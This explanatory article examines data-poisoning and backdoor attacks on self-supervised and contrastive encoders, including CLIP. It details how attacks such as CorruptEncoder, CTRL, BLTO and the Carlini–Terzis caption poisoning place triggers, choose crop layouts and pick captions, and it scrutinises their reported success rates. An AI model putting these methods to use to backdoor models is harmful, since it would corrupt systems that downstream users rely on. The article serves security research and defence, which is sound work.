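# The security of self-supervised learning against poisoned training data, and why it is less understood than that of supervised learning

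## What is self-supervised pretraining, and what could an adversary do with part of its data?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using targets taken from the data itself. For example, a developer hides a word in a sentence and trains the network to supply it, or crops one photograph twice and trains the network to match the two crops. Because nobody has to annotate the data, the training set can be as large as the web allows. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained on about 940 million public Instagram images, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that nobody reviews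 such scrapes before training.

That makes data poisoning possible, in which an adversary adds or changes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) described poisoning as largely unexplored for self-supervised models, although researchers had already studied it at length in supervised learning, where every training example carries a label. Researchers have developed more attacks since then, and judging them requires some knowledge of how the training works and what the reported success rates measure.

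### Pretraining and use

In an image classification model, an encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a classifier g turns the embedding into a class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) write the whole model as h = g ∘ f in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. In supervised learning, the developer trains both parts together on pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its label. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the prediction h(x) is from y. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled images, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Carlini and Terzis cite an estimate of several million dollars for labelling it.

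Self-supervised learning has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer trains only f, on inputs without any y. In the second, a user applies f to a task of their own, called the downstream task. The developer and the user are often different people. Pretraining costs more than most users can afford, so a large company typically pretrains an encoder and shares it with customers, as Jia and colleagues describe.

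One use that takes little compute is a linear probe, in which the user keeps the encoder fixed and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings of labelled images. Linear probes are also researchers' standard test of an encoder's quality. Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images, but it needs a text encoder alongside the image encoder. The user writes a description for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and assigns each image to the class whose description has the nearest embedding. In fine-tuning, the user continues to train the encoder itself on the downstream data. Jia and colleagues also use the term when the user freezes the encoder and trains only the layers on top, so a result "after fine-tuning" may not involve any change to the poisoned weights.

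Human labels enter only at the second stage, if at all, and Carlini and Terzis assume that their adversary has no access to the downstream data or training algorithm. This makes the attack harder than in the supervised setting, where an adversary can label a picture of a dog "cat" and training then pushes the model towards that answer. An adversary attacking an encoder can only try to move an embedding and hope that a classifier someone else builds later will classify it as intended.

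Semi-supervised learning, a different method also abbreviated SSL, combines a loss on unlabelled data with a classification loss on a few labelled examples, as Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*.

### What contrastive training optimises

Most of the poisoning research on images concerns contrastive learning, which trains an encoder by comparing views of images. The simplest example is SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). For every image in a batch, the training program makes two views by random augmentation, which crops and resizes the image, distorts its colours and blurs the result. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and all the other views in the batch serve as negatives. A batch of N images therefore gives each view one positive partner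 and 2(N − 1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives at the largest batch size the paper tested, 8,192.

The usual loss is InfoNCE, which goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For one view it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s^{-}_{k}/\tau)}$$

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the view's embedding and that of its positive partner, and s⁻ₖ is its similarity to the k-th of K negatives. Similarity usually means cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings after each is scaled to length one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity, and log is the natural logarithm. SimCLR computes the similarities on the output of a small network called the projection head, which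 the developer discards after training.

With τ = 0.5, a positive similarity of 0.9 and two negative similarities of 0.1, the positive contributes exp(0.9/0.5) = exp(1.8) ≈ 6.05. Each negative contributes exp(0.1/0.5) = exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22, for a total of 2.44. The fraction is 6.05/8.49 ≈ 0.71 and the loss is −log 0.71 ≈ 0.34. If the positive similarity is only 0.5, the positive contributes exp(1) ≈ 2.72, the fraction drops to 2.72/5.16 ≈ 0.53 and the loss rises to about 0.64. An encoder that gave all three candidates the same similarity would have a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10.

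Training can lower the loss by raising the positive similarity or lowering the negative ones. Starting from the second case, raising the positive similarity to 0.9 reduces the loss from 0.64 to 0.34, while lowering both negative similarities from 0.1 to −0.1 reduces it to about 0.47. The loss also depends strongly on the temperature, τ. When the positive similarity exceeds a negative one by 0.8, the positive gets about five times the negative's weight at τ = 0.5, and roughly 90,000 times at 0.07, the value that He and colleagues used.

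He and colleagues read the fraction as the output of a classifier with K + 1 options, one of which is correct. On that reading, InfoNCE is an ordinary classification loss in which the correct answer is "the other view of this same image" instead of a category that a person wrote down. Loss values from different papers may not be comparable. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), for example, derives a variant that leaves the positive out of the denominator. With the numbers from the first example, that variant would give about −0.91 instead of 0.34.

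No term in the formula refers to what the picture shows. Any feature that two views share and other images lack will lower the loss, even if a person would not consider it part of the picture's content. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem without an adversary. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and a colour histogram is enough to tell many images apart, so they conjectured that an encoder trained on crops alone could match views by colour. Stronger colour distortion made that shortcut harder, and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% at the weakest distortion they list to 63.2% at full strength. The same change lowered a supervised model's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. In contrastive learning, the augmentations define the task because they determine which features two views can still share.

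### Other self-supervised methods

SimCLR takes its negatives from the current batch, so it needs large batches. MoCo, from He and colleagues, keeps a queue of embeddings from earlier batches as negatives. It computes them with a second encoder whose weights follow those of the first very slowly, which keeps old and new embeddings comparable. BYOL, from Grill and colleagues, uses no negatives. One network learns to predict a second network's output for another view of the same image, and the second network is a slow-moving average of the first. SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020) proposed in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, also drops the slow-moving copy. It passes both views through the same encoder and uses a "stop-gradient", which treats one of the two outputs as a constant when updating the weights.

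Without negatives, the encoder can collapse, giving every image the same embedding so that every pair matches perfectly. When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient from SimSiam, it collapsed, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the chance level. Grill and colleagues present BYOL as an alternative to contrastive learning, but poisoning researchers usually test all four methods under the name "contrastive learning".

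Radford and colleagues' CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to match an image with its text instead of with another view. For a batch of N pairs, it computes all N × N similarities between images and texts. An InfoNCE loss, applied from image to text and from text to image, raises the similarities of the N true pairs and lowers the N² − N others. At CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step includes more than a billion mismatched pairs. The only augmentation is a random crop of the image.

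Whether this counts as self-supervised is partly a matter of taste. Radford and colleagues list four earlier papers on learning from images with text, which call the approach unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively. Jia and colleagues count CLIP as self-supervised, which is sensible for security purposes because nobody wrote or checked the captions as labels for a task. Captions do give an adversary more to manipulate, since whoever supplies an image can also supply its text.

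Language models also use self-supervised pretraining. To train BERT, a text model that Jia and colleagues use as their example, the program hides a fraction of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model learns to restore them. GPT models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Image models can likewise learn by reconstructing a corrupted or missing part of a picture. All of these methods take their targets from the data, but none of them has to compare positive and negative pairs, so a finding about contrastive encoders does not necessarily apply to them.

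### What the adversary wants and controls

In targeted poisoning, the adversary wants the finished system to assign a particular wrong class to one input, such as a particular photograph, and to work as before on everything else. A backdoor is broader because the adversary wants the system to assign their chosen class to any input that carries a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch in one corner. Li and colleagues write this as two conditions on the system h. For every triggered input x\*, h(x\*) = t, where t is the class the adversary chose, and for every clean input x, h(x) = y, where y is its true class. Indiscriminate poisoning, which Jia and colleagues call untargeted, lowers accuracy in general. They point out that it can amount to denial of service, because nobody will use an encoder that performs badly.

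A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so the adversary needs a way to put the trigger into the deployed system's inputs. Targeted poisoning requires no such access but works only on the input chosen beforehand. Indiscriminate poisoning is the hardest to hide because an ordinary accuracy test may expose it.

Adversaries' powers vary even more than their goals. *DEFUSE* (2026), which proposes a defence for pretrained encoders, separates two cases. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to the unlabelled training set and knows only that somebody will run self-supervised learning on it. In training manipulation, the attacker controls the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and publishes the finished encoder for others to download. *FIDA* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calls the second case model injection, and gives BadEncoder as the foundational example.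 BadEncoder starts from a clean encoder and adjusts its weights until inputs containing the trigger receive the embeddings the attacker wants, while clean inputs keep normal ones.

An attacker who controls training can write the desired misbehaviour directly into the loss, while one who only contributes data has to cause it through augmentations and a loss that someone else chose. Papers list both kinds of attack together, but a high success rate for BadEncoder, which requires control of training, is not evidence of what a poisoned web scrape can do. Federated learning, in which several parties train one encoder without pooling their data, falls between the two. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews an attack in which a few malicious participants poison their own data and send the resulting model updates to be merged with everyone else's.

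Even adversaries who only contribute data differ in what they know. Li and colleagues assume an adversary who doesn't know the model or the training method but has a small number of images of the target class from the same distribution as the training set. Carlini and Terzis test two versions of their targeted attack. In one, the adversary knows the exact class descriptions that the zero-shot classifier will use, and in the other, the adversary takes captions from the training data. Their backdoor attack uses only the second, weaker assumption.

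### How studies measure success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the adversary's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Both matter for a backdoor, because a visibly broken model will not be used. Clean accuracy should be compared with that of an encoder trained on the same data without the poison, and Carlini and Terzis report that none of their poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy.

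Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images with a trigger that alters an image's frequency spectrum. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their SimCLR encoder reached an attack success rate of 98.3% with a clean accuracy of 82.1%. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack success rate was 42.4% and the clean accuracy was 47.8%. The attack success rate was lower on ImageNet100, but random guessing would hit the target class only about 1% of the time there, against 10% on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet100 encoder also got fewer than half of the ordinary images right.

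The chance level also helps to interpret weak results. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares several attacks on SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, PoisonedEncoder never rose above the 10% that guessing would give. SSL-Backdoor, which pastes a visible patch onto images, reached about 13% on MoCo v2 and 39% on BYOL. BLTO, which optimises its trigger for contrastive training, exceeded 90% on all four methods. *DSBA* (2026), however, cites 84.63% for BLTO under SimSiam. An attack's success rate can change with the training method, the dataset and other training choices.

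Targeted poisoning has to be measured differently because there is only one chosen input, which a given model either misclassifies or does not. Carlini and Terzis therefore trained 32 models and measured how often the attack succeeded. For backdoors they needed 32 models for every configuration, since each model could hold only one backdoor, and testing three poisoning rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Most groups cannot train that many models. Even with 32, the success rate has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so small differences between such results mean little.

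Whether a backdoor works also depends on how the encoder is used downstream. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work under zero-shot classification but fail under a linear probe. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) observes that most studies test poisoned encoders on classification or object detection, and seldom on other uses such as clustering, which groups embeddings without labels.

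Then there is the amount of poison. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the adversary controls, and it is easy to confuse with their number. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned images, which comes to 300 images. The same percentages mean very different amounts of work on other datasets:

| Training set | Examples | 1% of them | 0.01% of them |
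|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 30,000 | 300 |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | 4 million | 40,000 |

The 1% that Li and colleagues used on ImageNet100 is 500 images. Their poisoning rate is a hundred times that of the attack on Conceptual Captions, but they used less than twice as many poisoned examples. Reviews sometimes omit the poisoning rate. Kuniyilh and Machacy list a success rate above 90% for the attack of Carlini and Terzis in a table with no column for the poisoning rate, whereas the original paper gives about 50% for zero-shot classifiers at a rate of 0.01%.

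When an adversary has to place each poisoned example on the web, the number of examples reflects the effort required better than their share of the data does. If an attack needs a fixed share, the adversary must place proportionally more examples as the training set grows. A larger training set doesn't offer this protection against an attack that needs a fixed number of examples, and 300 images among CLIP's 400 million pairs would be a poisoning rate of 0.000075%.

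## How can poisoned images steer a model that is never shown labels?

In supervised learning, an adversary can plant a backdoor by pasting a trigger onto pictures of all kinds and labelling every one of them "dog". The trigger is the only thing those pictures have in common, so training connects it with the label. Images scraped for contrastive learning have no labels to falsify, so the adversary can only influence what the two views of each poisoned image contain.

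To make a later classifier see a dog, the poison has to give images with the trigger almost the same embedding as ordinary dogs. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, wrote this aim as an optimisation problem for targeted poisoning. In simplified form, for one chosen image x, it reads

$$\max_{P}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{z\in R}\cos\big(f_P(x),\,f_P(z)\big)$$

Here R is a set of ordinary images, called reference images, from the class the adversary wants, and f_P is the encoder trained on the clean data plus the poisoned images P. The adversary can't solve this exactly, because to learn how a change in P would affect the similarity, they would have to follow the change through a whole training run, on data they have not seen and with a loss they don't know.

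Attacks get around the lack of labels by exploiting features that many contrastive methods share, especially random augmentations. Attacks designed for supervised learning don't carry over easily. Liu and colleagues adapted Witches' Brew, which uses gradients to optimise poison for supervised classifiers, by using a clean encoder and the contrastive loss function. The adapted attack succeeded in at most one of ten runs in each of six settings.

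Even a successful shift in the embeddings can fail to produce the intended error. When Liu and colleagues tried each of ten classes as the target, most gave a success rate of 100%, but "monkey" gave 56% and "dog" only 11%. The downstream classifier recognised 54% of ordinary monkeys and 50% of ordinary dogs, compared with an average of about 72% for the other classes. If the classifier often fails to recognise dogs, moving an image's embedding close to those of dogs does little to get the image labelled "dog".

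### A patch that appears on only one class

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, used an attack that later papers call SSL-Backdoor. They chose one class of ImageNet100, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a small coloured square at a random position on half of its training images. This came to about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. (Their version of ImageNet100 has about 130,000 images, not the 50,000 in the table above.)

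The poisoned images still show Rottweilers. Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the square gives the encoder an easy way to match two views of an image, because it looks nearly the same in both while the visible part of the dog changes. Since the square appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as another Rottweiler feature, like coat colour. At test time, adding the square to a picture of something else moves that picture's representation towards those of Rottweilers.

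Another possible explanation is that the square sometimes falls inside only one of the two crops, and training then pulls a view with the square towards a view of the dog without it. To test this, Saha and colleagues made the square appear in only one view. On average, the classifier assigned 52 patched images from other classes to the target class, compared with 461 in the normal attack and 23 with a clean encoder. Most of the effect therefore depends on the square appearing in both views.

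The attacker also has to concentrate the patch on one class. When Saha and colleagues instead added it to about 6,500 images chosen at random from all classes, accuracy on patched test images fell by about five percentage points. The targeted attack caused a similar drop with a tenth as many images, and it also directed many of the errors to one class.

Saha and colleagues also tried the attack on three methods that don't train a model to represent two views of an image similarly. Jigsaw learns to put shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. Neither showed much of a backdoor, but both encoders were only about 20% accurate on clean images, so they would probably have been poor at associating anything with a class. A masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, was much more accurate and showed only a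 small effect, but they fine-tuned the whole model on clean labelled images, which may have weakened the backdoor.

They reported counts of false positives, meaning patched test images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the target class. With 4,950 test images from other classes, the counts convert to success rates as follows:

| Training method | Average false positives | Share of 4,950 | Lowest and highest of ten runs |
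|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 9% | 2% to 30% |
| BYOL | 1,442 | 29% | 6% to 74% |
| MSF | 830 | 17% | under 1% to 51% |

MSF is a relative of BYOL that also pulls a view towards the nearest neighbours of its partner. Each of the ten runs used a different class and a different patch, so the results don't show which of the two caused the wide spread. On MoCo v2, patching every image of the class (1% of the data) raised the average to 34%, while patching about 65 images (0.05%) had almost no effect.

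### Crops that show different things

In SSL-Backdoor, both views come from the same picture of a dog, so the loss never directly compares the trigger with a different dog. An adversary can force that comparison by putting two things into one image. Random cropping sometimes produces one view of each, and the loss treats them as a positive pair, just as it would two views of a single object. Training then pulls their embeddings together.

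Liu and colleagues' attack, PoisonedEncoder, applies this to targeted poisoning. Each poisoned image combines the photograph the adversary wants misread with a reference image from the desired class. In one of their examples, the adversary wants a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack uses no trigger, which may help explain why it did no better than chance in some comparisons that measured how well a trigger works.

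Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pretraining data, which was 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures. They trained classifiers for three downstream tasks. The attack succeeded in 70% to 80% of runs on everyday objects, 90% to 100% on detecting face masks and 40% to 50% on satellite images. In one setting, the attack raised the average similarity between the chosen image and the reference images from 0.18 to 0.69. Each success rate comes from only ten runs with one chosen image each, so a rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The attack could also target all three tasks at once. Its success was similar when each task had its own 1% of poison, and lower when the tasks shared a single 1%.

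How often two crops show different things depends on the size of the crops, which the developer chooses, and on the layout of the image, which the adversary chooses. As a simplified example, take a picture of width 1 with one object filling the left half and another filling the right half. A crop of width s can start anywhere from 0 to 1 − s, and it lies entirely in the left half if it starts before 0.5 − s. The probability that two crops land in different halves is therefore

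$$2\left(\frac{0.5-s}{1-s}\right)^{2}$$

This gives a probability of about 0.40 for s = 0.1 and 0.16 for s = 0.3. The probability is zero once a crop is half as wide as the picture. It also depends on the layout. If one object filled four-fifths of the picture, the probability at s = 0.1 would fall from 0.40 to 0.17.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, did this calculation in two dimensions for a backdoor attack they named CorruptEncoder. Their poisoned images contain an object from the target class and a trigger, both placed on an unrelated background. Since crop sizes vary during training, they averaged over them:

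$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_{0}^{S} p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here S is the largest crop size, p₁(s) is the probability that a crop of size s lies inside the object, and p₂(s) is the probability that another crop contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. The two conditions differ because part of a dog is often enough to recognise a dog, while the trigger is small and has to be complete. Very small crops cannot hold the trigger, and large ones tend to include both the trigger and the object. Zhang and colleagues chose the layout that maximises p. When they varied the proportions of the image, the attack success rate peaked at the values they had calculated.

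Zhang and colleagues cut the object out of its photograph because an adversary with few reference images has to reuse them, and the encoder might otherwise associate the trigger with the repeated background. With three reference images and 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of the data, CorruptEncoder reached success rates of 72% to 96% on four downstream tasks, averaged over three runs. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of a clean encoder's. They also tested PoisonedEncoder with a patch trigger, which reached 44% to 77% on the same tasks. They state that SSL-Backdoor's originally reported success rates were below 10%, which is correct for MoCo v2 but too low for BYOL and MSF.

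Experiments by Zhang and colleagues also support the explanation based on cropping. On the task where CorruptEncoder normally succeeded 90% of the time, training without random cropping reduced its success rate to 2%, about the same as for a clean encoder. When cropping was the only augmentation, the rate was still 69%. But without cropping, the encoder's clean accuracy was only 31%, so the attack might have failed because the encoder had learned little. A further test makes that less likely. They kept random cropping but took the second crop from close to the first, so that the two would usually show the same thing. The attack's success rate fell to 0.9%, while clean accuracy was still 56%, compared with 61% under normal training.

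CorruptEncoder can still fail if the downstream classifier misclassifies the reference object, as happened with the dogs in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A second version, CorruptEncoder+, uses some of the poisoned images to train the encoder to produce similar features for the reference object and other images of its class. This raised the attack's success rate on the same task from 90% to 98%.

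Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that attacks of this kind leave another source of failure. If the adversary puts the trigger on a picture of a panda, the embedding still reflects the panda. Let u be the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length one, and v the embedding of the panda with the trigger. Then v has a part of length a in the direction of u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it, and the similarity is

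$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^{2}+\lVert v_{\perp}\rVert^{2}}}$$

With a = 0.6 and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shortening the remainder to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95 with a unchanged. An adversary can therefore increase the similarity a lot by making the encoder ignore the panda whenever the trigger is present.

Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on ordinary pictures of other things and combines each one with a reference image. When the crops fall as intended, training pulls the picture with the trigger towards the target class. Because that picture differs from one poisoned image to the next, the encoder learns to ignore it. With about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet100, the attack success rate was 97% on SimSiam, 85% on MoCo v2, 71% on BYOL and 65% on SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 73% to 86%. The paper gives the CIFAR-10 poisoning rate as 0.5%, but it poisoned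 about 2,500 of 50,000 images, which is 5%.

Chen and colleagues also fed the intended pairs directly into training, which an adversary who only contributes data cannot do. On ImageNet100, the attack then succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on all four methods. For SimCLR, this was 33 percentage points higher than with poisoned images, which suggests that the randomness of cropping still limits the attack considerably. There was no such gap for SimSiam.

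### Triggers that survive augmentation

Random cropping can also remove a trigger. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, repeated SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. The attack's success rate was between 33% and 53%, depending on the training method, when the patch was placed at random positions. The rate fell to about 11%, close to chance, when the patch was always in the lower right corner, where many crops miss it.

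Their own attack, CTRL, uses a trigger that covers the whole image. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and CTRL strengthens a few of them. Because the added pattern repeats across the image, every crop contains some of it. CTRL changes only the colour information, not the brightness, because people notice small changes in colour less easily. As in SSL-Backdoor, the adversary adds the pattern only to images of the target class. In a later study of defences, Li and colleagues call this "symmetric alignment" because both views contain the trigger.

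To explain why this ties the trigger to the class, Li and colleagues use a simplified model in which the embedding of a triggered image is a mixture of two others:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here x is a clean image of the target class, r is the trigger, x\* is the image with the trigger added, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the trigger contributes to the embedding. Training raises the similarity between two views of x\*. Let c and d be the embeddings of the clean image and the trigger in the first view, and c′ and d′ those in the second. Multiplying out the two mixtures then gives

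$$\text{similarity} = (1-\alpha)^2\,(c\cdot c') + \alpha^2\,(d\cdot d') + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(c\cdot d' + d\cdot c')$$

The first term rewards the encoder for matching the clean image with itself, and the second for matching the trigger with itself. The last one, the cross term, rewards it for giving the trigger and the target class similar embeddings, which is what the adversary wants. The weights depend on α:

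| α | Clean image with itself, (1 − α)² | Trigger with itself, α² | Trigger with target class, α(1 − α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

A stronger trigger is not always better, because the weight of the cross term is greatest at α = 0.5. A faint trigger contributes too little to the embedding. When the trigger dominates, at α = 0.9, the model can make the two views similar just by recognising the trigger in both, so training puts little pressure on it to connect the trigger with the class.

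The model is approximate, since real encoders do not mix embeddings exactly like this. Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the similarity that matters at test time, between an image of another class with the trigger and a clean image of the target class. If the encoder matches views closely and spreads its embeddings evenly, the expected similarity is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is a small number. For ε = 0.1, this bound rises from about 0.14 at α = 0.2 to 0.40 at α = 0.5, peaks at about 0.55 near α = 0.78, and falls back to 0.40 at α = 0.9. The two calculations give different best strengths, but both are between the extremes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the success rate also rose and then fell as they strengthened the trigger.

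With 1% of the data poisoned, CTRL had the following attack success rates:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 62% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69% | 42% | 84% |
| ImageNet100 | 20% | 38% | 39% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but reaching it required a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned images. The rate also depended on the encoder's architecture. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it fell from 85% with the usual ResNet-18 to 38% with the smaller ShuffleNet-V2.

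A trigger that works under one set of augmentations may fail under another. Li and colleagues trained with cropping, flipping, colour changes and greyscale conversion, but without the blurring that SimCLR originally included. When Chen and colleagues compared CTRL with Noisy Alignment, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11% to 22% with blur and 40% to 81% without it. Blurring removes fine detail, so it probably weakens a trigger made of fine waves.

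*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) introduces BLTO, an attack that designs its trigger by simulating the victim's training. The paper gives two reasons why earlier triggers fail. Augmentation can damage the pattern, and contrastive training tends to spread embeddings evenly, which can separate triggered images from the target class again. In BLTO, the adversary trains their own encoder on poisoned data, then adjusts a second network, which generates the trigger, so that triggered images land near the target class even after random augmentation. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* describes the adversary as alternating between these two steps. The adversary hopes that a trigger that works on the simulated encoder will also work on the real one, and the BLTO paper reports that it does under various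 training setups.

Poisoning may explain less of BLTO's high success rates than it seems to. Chen and colleagues measured about 99% on CIFAR-10 for all four training methods, but the trigger also achieved 80% to 90% on encoders trained without poison. Its pattern apparently resembles the target class so closely that a clean encoder confuses the two. After they corrected for this, BLTO's rates fell to 9% to 18% on CIFAR-10 and 23% to 47% on ImageNet100. They were promoting a rival attack, so an independent check would be useful, but the comparison with a clean encoder is fair. Saha and colleagues made the same comparison for their patches, which sent fewer than 0.5% of images to the target class with a clean encoder.

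### What the adversary needs to have and know

None of the six attacks requires control over the training or knowledge of the exact pretraining method, but they differ in other ways:

| Attack | Images of the target class | Knowledge of the downstream task | Target class in the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | About 650, half of the class | None | Yes, the poisoned images belong to it |
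| PoisonedEncoder | 50 | The task and the image to be misread | Not required |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 | The task and one of its classes | Not required |
| Noisy Alignment | About 650, plus as many other pictures | None beyond the target class | Yes in the main experiments |
| CTRL | Several hundred | None | Yes, the poisoned images belong to it |
| BLTO | A small set known to show the class | None | Yes |

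CorruptEncoder needs more knowledge of the victim to achieve its low number. Zhang and colleagues took their reference images from the test set of the downstream task, so the images closely resembled those used to train the classifier. Liu and colleagues did the same for PoisonedEncoder. If an adversary collects pictures elsewhere, the classifier may recognize them less reliably.

In attacks that need no knowledge of the downstream task, the adversary cannot be sure which error will result. When Li and colleagues pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-100 and used it to classify CIFAR-10, the trigger lowered accuracy from 56% to 21%. If a downstream task lacked the target class, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes, such as bus or train when the target was "truck". Saha and colleagues found much the same when they targeted Rottweiler in an encoder trained on all 1,000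 ImageNet classes. The five classes that gained the most triggered images were all dog breeds, but Rottweiler received only 1,013 of about 50,000, or 2%. These errors could still be enough for an adversary who only wants an image misclassified as a dog.

Sources disagree about whether PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder can work when the pretraining data already contains the target class. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* argues that both attacks depend on the class's absence, because many clean images from it would interfere with the association, and both did fail in its tests on CIFAR-10. But CorruptEncoder's best result, 96%, comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 classes for pretraining and for the downstream task. PoisonedEncoder succeeded in eight of ten runs with CIFAR-10 for pretraining and STL10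 for the downstream task, and these two datasets share nine of their ten classes. The presence of the class therefore cannot fully explain the failures. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little room for an object and a trigger in separate crops and may have contributed to CorruptEncoder's failure. Researchers could test the effect of the class's presence by removing it from a pretraining set, replacing it with the same number of other images and repeating the attack.

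## Why do image–text models need so few poisoned examples?

An adversary who poisons an image-only encoder depends on random crops to bring the trigger and the target class together. With CLIP, the adversary can use the caption instead. Suppose an adversary posts a picture of a street with a small patch in one corner and captions it "a photo of a banana". The contrastive loss treats the picture and the caption as a true pair and pulls their embeddings together, even if the picture contains no banana.

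The caption also works almost like a label, because training on the poisoned pair directly shortens the distance between image and text that a zero-shot classifier later measures.

The difference is that a label is fixed, while a caption has an embedding that training can change. CLIP can bring the street picture and the banana caption together by moving the picture's embedding, the caption's embedding or both. If only the caption moves, the image encoder stays clean and the attack fails. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the poisoned images with many different captions for the target class. In their notation, the poison for one chosen image x′ is

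$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

where C is a set of captions that mention the class. With a single caption, moving its embedding might be the easiest way to lower the loss. With many, the model would have to move all of them, and changing the embedding of one image is simpler. To find suitable captions, Carlini and Terzis searched the training data for the name of the class. Some results were misleading (a caption about a basketball hoop on a house turned up for "basketball"), but most described the right thing.

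### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study poisoning in models of this kind. They trained CLIP from scratch with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the image encoder. Their training sets were Conceptual Captions and a subset of YFCC, another collection of captioned web images, with 15 million pairs. For targeted poisoning, they chose an image at random and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the wrong answer. The main zero-shot results, each based on 32 models, were:

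| Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Backdoor | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

The two targeted attacks had the same poisoning rate, but the one on the larger dataset succeeded half as often despite using five times as many poisoned pairs. If each success rate comes from 32 trials, the difference is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

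Targeted poisoning needs so few examples because the training data include the exact image that the adversary wants the model to misclassify. The model only has to memorize the captions paired with that image, and Carlini and Terzis point out that contrastive models fit their training data much more closely than new data. A backdoor has to work on images the model has never seen. For this attack, Carlini and Terzis put the same 16-by-16-pixel patch, covering about 0.5% of the image's area, on many different images so that only the patch predicted the captions.

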